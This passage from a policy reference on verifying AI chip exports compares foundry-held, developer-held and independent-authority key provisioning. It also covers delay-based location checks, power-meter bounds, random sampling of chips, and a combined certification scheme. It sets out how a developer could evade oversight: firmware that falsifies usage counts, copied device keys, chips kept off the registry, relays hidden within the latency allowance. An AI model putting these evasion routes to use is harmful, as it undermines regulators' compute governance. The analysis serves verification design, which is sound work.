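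The same text would require reports to the Commerce Department about attempts to spoof or falsify a mechanism, which would presumably include using a copied key. It would also allow, but not require, the department to record the location and user of every exported chip, as Rehman points out. Such a record would be the closest thing in the bill to an independent registry. An earlier draft avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. An authority that only signed certificates would fit within that limit.

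The duty in the March text applies when someone exports a chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it generally wouldn't cover a TPU that stays in Google's American data centers. It might cover a TPU that Google ships to its own data center abroad, if the TPU meets the bill's definition of an advanced chip, because an export doesn't require a sale. The transfer language might also cover chips moving between contractors in Taiwan, though that doesn't appear to be the bill's purpose.

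The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says working prototypes already exist on H100 chips.

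NVIDIA has also built its own location software. According to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), it was an optional update that would use the chips' confidential computing features to indicate which country they were in. NVIDIA had demonstrated it privately but not released it by December 2025. The software is for NVIDIA's GPUs, so it would not cover a TPU. It could offer the same advantage as Intel's certificates for a GPU in another company's data center, but not for a GPU that NVIDIA runs itself.

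Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report in which two sources said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses similar technology to locate its TPUs across its data centers and guard against theft and other security breaches. If the sources are right, location checks on TPUs are practical at scale. But Alphabet is checking chips whose keys Google presumably controls, so an outside verifier would need independent evidence for those keys before relying on the results.

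Outside auditors might supply some of that evidence. AI companies promised to hire them under a White House accord of September 2026, but that promise doesn't settle whether the auditors will examine provisioning. An auditor could review a company's safety controls thoroughly without visiting a chip factory, just as NCC Group reviewed Private AI Compute without inspecting a key station. An audit would cover provisioning only if its terms included the certificate authority, the registry, the firmware-signing keys and the contractor's test floor. Such an audit of Google could cover the TPUs in its American data centers, which the Chip Security Act would mostly leave out.

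## How the three arrangements compare

The table below compares foundry-held, developer-held and independent-authority provisioning by who could cause each of five failures. It covers the hardest case, in which the developer under suspicion also operates the chips. It assumes that an independent authority lets each chip generate its own secret, because an authority that kept copies of the secrets could forge reports.

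| Failure | Foundry-held | Developer-held | Independent-authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a chip that does not exist | Foundry or packager; the developer needs their help | Developer alone | Authority; the developer needs its help or must fool its equipment |
| Copied device secret | Foundry or packager; also the developer, through firmware or circuit design | Developer alone | Developer alone, through firmware or circuit design |
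| Real chip missing from the registry | Foundry or packager; the developer needs their help | Developer alone | Developer alone, by keeping the chip away from the authority |
| Bribed or coerced certifier | Possible, since the developer is the contractor's customer | No bribe needed, since the certifier is the suspect | Possible, depending on who funds and hosts the authority |
| Genuine firmware signs false data | Developer alone | Developer alone | Developer alone, unless the authority must also approve firmware |

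Under foundry-held provisioning, the developer can still copy the secrets, because it designs the circuit and signs the firmware and so can build a way to read a secret out. It might not even need to build one if it receives the secrets with the factory's test data. Giving the secrets to a foundry therefore lets the foundry forge reports without stopping the developer from doing so.

The foundry is less likely than an authority to miss chips, because it handles every die before the developer can hide any. An authority can certify only the chips that somebody brings to it. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program.

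The harm a bribed certifier can do depends on what it holds. A foundry that stores device secrets could give the developer working copies of them. An authority that has only a signing key could certify a false chip, but doing so would leave a registry entry that an inspector can try to match to a physical chip.

### Why a better certifier does not fix the firmware

Suppose a chip performs 8 × 10²⁰ operations in a day and its firmware reports 4 × 10²⁰. The chip signs the report (*n*, *m*, *x*), where *n* is the verifier's random number, *m* the firmware measurement and *x* the false count. The verifier then makes two checks:

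1. The certifier's signature on the chip's public key *P* is valid.
2. The chip's signature on (*n*, *m*, *x*) is valid under *P*.

The first check does not include the count *x*, so changing the certifier cannot affect the count. The second check succeeds because the real chip signed the false number with its real key. The measurement *m* doesn't help if the approved firmware itself halves the count.

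The remedy is to have an outsider review the firmware and to make the chip require that outsider's signature. An authority could do this under any of the three arrangements, even if it had no part in provisioning.

### Why location reports are easier to check

False firmware does less damage to a location report, because the verifier's own server measures the delay and no firmware can make a signal travel faster than light. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested this method on rented NVIDIA chips. With 167 servers at known locations, it placed a V100 within 270 kilometers of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoy locations. It placed a newer B200 within 44 kilometers. The precision depended on how close the nearest servers were, so a regulator would want servers near the borders it cares about.

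A regulator that wants a tighter limit than the speed of light gives has to decide how slow an honest answer can be. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, estimate how far away an operator could hide a chip within that allowance:

*d* = *v* × (*T* − *T*ₘᵢₙ) / 2

Here *v* is the speed of light in fiber, about 200,000 kilometers per second, *T* is the longest delay the verifier accepts, and *T*ₘᵢₙ is the delay of the fastest honest answer. Each millisecond of gap between *T* and *T*ₘᵢₙ lets a relay span about 100 kilometers of fiber undetected. In simulations of an ordinary 5G connection, the gap was 39.28 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of about 3,900 kilometers. A low-latency 5G service cut the gap to 2.60 milliseconds, or about 260 kilometers. The simulations had one device on an otherwise idle cell, so the gap might be larger in a busy data center.

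The formula does not account for the developer's control of firmware. The developer could make every chip respond slowly while the verifier was choosing *T*, then let a distant chip respond at full speed. A verifier that uses the plain speed-of-light bound avoids this trick but gets a larger circle.

Petrie and colleagues describe a more private version in which the chip measures its own distance from a server and reports only that it is in an allowed area. This would appeal to companies that don't want to disclose where their data centers are, but the location claim would then depend on the chip's firmware, as a usage count does. If a developer is under suspicion, the outside server should do the timing. Even then, the method fails if firmware leaks the private key to a computer at the claimed site.

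Nothing outside the chip limits a usage count as tightly, but electricity gives a rough check. Baker and colleagues propose comparing declared work with readings from power meters and other sensors that the verifier trusts. The basic relation is

operations ≤ energy used × most operations the chip can do per joule

Suppose a chip can do at most 10¹³ operations per joule, an invented round figure. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then need at least 10¹³ joules, or about 2.8 gigawatt-hours. If the meters recorded only 2 gigawatt-hours, the run could not have happened in that building. A reading of 5 gigawatt-hours would not show whether the run happened, since the chips might have spent the energy answering users' requests.

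The efficiency figure may come from the developer. If the chip could really do 2 × 10¹³ operations per joule, the run would need only 1.4 gigawatt-hours, less than the 2 gigawatt-hours the meters recorded. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip with known ones for a rough check of the designer's performance claims, or scanning its circuits for a precise one. The meters also wouldn't cover any building the verifier didn't know about.

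### What a random check of 300 chips can find

A regulator could also inspect some of the chips on the registry. Suppose 1 percent of them are irregular, perhaps because no real chip exists behind the entry or because somebody altered the circuit. The formula for sampling Apple's certificates applies here too, so if an inspector picks 300 at random, the chance of picking at least one irregular chip is

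1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The inspector also has to recognize the problem. If inspection recognizes a fraction *q* of irregular chips, the chance of finding one becomes

1 − (1 − 0.01*q*)³⁰⁰

This is about 78 percent when *q* is 0.5 and only 26 percent when *q* is 0.1.

The value of *q* depends on the fraud and the test. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly staged non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. The replicas had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, so an inspector who only read labels would have found nothing wrong. Asking each chip to sign a fresh random number would immediately expose a non-working replica but not a copied key, because the real chip would still answer correctly.

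A regulator could measure *q* by planting tampered chips among the real ones. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a post on a forum run by the blockchain research group Flashbots, suggests committing to a secret list of planted chips and revealing it after the inspection. If inspectors caught 12 of 20 planted chips, *q* would be about 0.6 for that kind of tampering, and a sample of 300 would have about an 84 percent chance of finding a problem. The post also suggests choosing the sample with public randomness so that neither side could steer the choice.

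Fleet size matters only because it affects the share of chips that are irregular. A thousand irregular chips are 1 percent of a fleet of 100,000 but 0.1 percent of a fleet of a million, where the inspector would need to check about 3,000 chips for the same 95 percent chance. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies similar reasoning to finding a forbidden training run. It multiplies the share of chips that took part by the chance that such a chip saved a trace of the run. If 10 percent took part and half of those saved a trace, checking 59 chips would be enough. But the trace exists only if the firmware records it accurately, so this kind of sampling depends on solving the firmware problem first.

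Avellar and Grunewald propose requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours, so that inspectors would not have to travel to every chip. They argue that this would add little to normal maintenance, citing a supercomputing center that replaced about 0.45 percent of its chips each year. At that rate, a fleet of a million chips would need 4,500 replacements a year, so 300 requests would add little. For a fleet of 100,000, the same 300 requests would increase replacements by two thirds.

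This sampling would not reveal chips that are missing from the registry. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and registers 97,000. The inspector draws every sample from the 97,000, so the other 3,000 can never be selected. Even inspecting all 97,000 would not show whether the developer had hidden 3,000 chips, 30,000 or none.

An inspector can't find unregistered chips by starting from the registry. Picking machines from the data center floor and looking them up in the registry would expose any of those machines' chips that are missing from it. Only a count from the factory or intelligence from another source would reveal chips in a secret building.

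### A combined arrangement

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique protects chip manufacturing well enough, and argues for several layers of defense with help from neutral verification bodies. For identity keys, a regulator could combine the strongest parts of the three arrangements. The combination below is this reference's own, and none of the proposals discussed here contains all of it.

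1. The foundry records each die's ID, publishes a fingerprint of the list and gives the authority the die count.
2. The chip generates its own secret. At the final test, a sealed reader belonging to the authority records the chip's public key and die IDs.
3. The developer signs a certificate for that public key.
4. The authority compares the certificate with its reader's record, countersigns it and adds the chip to an append-only registry.
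5. Verifiers accept only certificates with both signatures, and the authority regularly compares the registry with the foundry's count.

The authority here mostly watches and countersigns, so it never holds a device secret. The next table lists who would have to cooperate to cause each failure.

| Failure | Who must take part |
|---|---|
| Certificate for a chip that does not exist | Developer and authority, using the IDs of scrapped dies; or developer and packager, if they can connect a fake chip to the authority's reader |
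| Copied device secret | Developer alone |
| Real chip missing from the registry | Developer and foundry, if the foundry understates its count; or developer and packager, if the packager reports working chips as scrap |
| Bribed or coerced certifier | Developer and authority; an outsider would have to corrupt both |
| Genuine firmware signs false data | Developer alone |

The combination works best against an outsider, such as a thief or a hostile government, who would need both signatures to certify a false chip. It is weaker against the developer, who already has one signature and needs only the authority's. As with Apple's two roots of trust, the second signature adds little if someone can obtain both through the same pressure. Dividing the authority's key among several bodies would make bribery harder.

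Collusion over missing chips may also be easier than it appears from the table, because the foundry and the packager may be the same company. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that TSMC dominates both kinds of work for advanced AI chips. If TSMC did both for a chip, it could understate the number of dies and invent the scrap records.

The makers of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory packaged next to the compute dies, could provide a second count. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it. If each accelerator used eight stacks and the memory makers had shipped 800,000, the regulator would expect about 100,000 accelerators. Stockpiles and breakage would make this estimate less exact, but a developer hiding thousands of chips would have to explain where the memory for those chips went or persuade another company to lie.

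The developer can still copy a secret or falsify a report without anyone's help, most easily through firmware. Requiring the authority's signature on all firmware, including the program that runs during provisioning, would therefore reduce the remaining risk more than any further change to the certificates. To do either, the developer would then need the authority's cooperation, a flaw that the authority's reviewers missed, or a backdoor in the circuit. Finding a backdoor would still require taking sample chips apart.

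### What the combination would cost

Developer-held provisioning is the cheapest arrangement because it is closest to what companies already do. The combination would add work at the factory, but it needn't slow the test line much, because the tester has to read the public key anyway and the countersignature can come days later. The weak point would be the authority's reader. If it broke down for an hour on a line that finishes a chip every ten seconds, 360 chips would be left waiting, so each plant would need a spare. An authority that installed the secrets itself would disrupt the line more, because no chip could leave until the authority's machine had installed its secret.

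Access to the plants may be harder to arrange than the equipment. Foundry-held and developer-held provisioning don't require any new party to enter the plants, but the combination puts outsiders on a contractor's test floor, where they might see other customers' products. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen facilities making the most advanced classes of chips as of 2023, so there are few foundries to negotiate with. But test contractors add more sites, and a developer could move work to one that the authority had not yet reached.

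The developer would also have to show the authority its production volumes, which Cankaya's published fingerprint, used alone, would keep secret. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that manufacturers report production volumes, technical specifications and sales records to an international body. The combination would require only the production volumes, and the authority could keep them confidential.

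A new factory process would not help with chips already in data centers. Replacing them would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Certifying the existing chips in place would be far cheaper but less secure.

Some outside checks would also work on existing hardware. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that delay-based location checks would cost under $1 million for firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for servers. These checks would need chips with a usable key, whereas the radio that Rajaraman and colleagues propose would have to go inside the package of a new chip. Baker and colleagues' power meters could go into existing buildings, although how to interpret the readings still needs research. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a way to recognize individual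 chips by a measured fingerprint of the hardware, without vendor keys. So far it claims this only for cooperative hosts, and a developer with something to hide would not cooperate.
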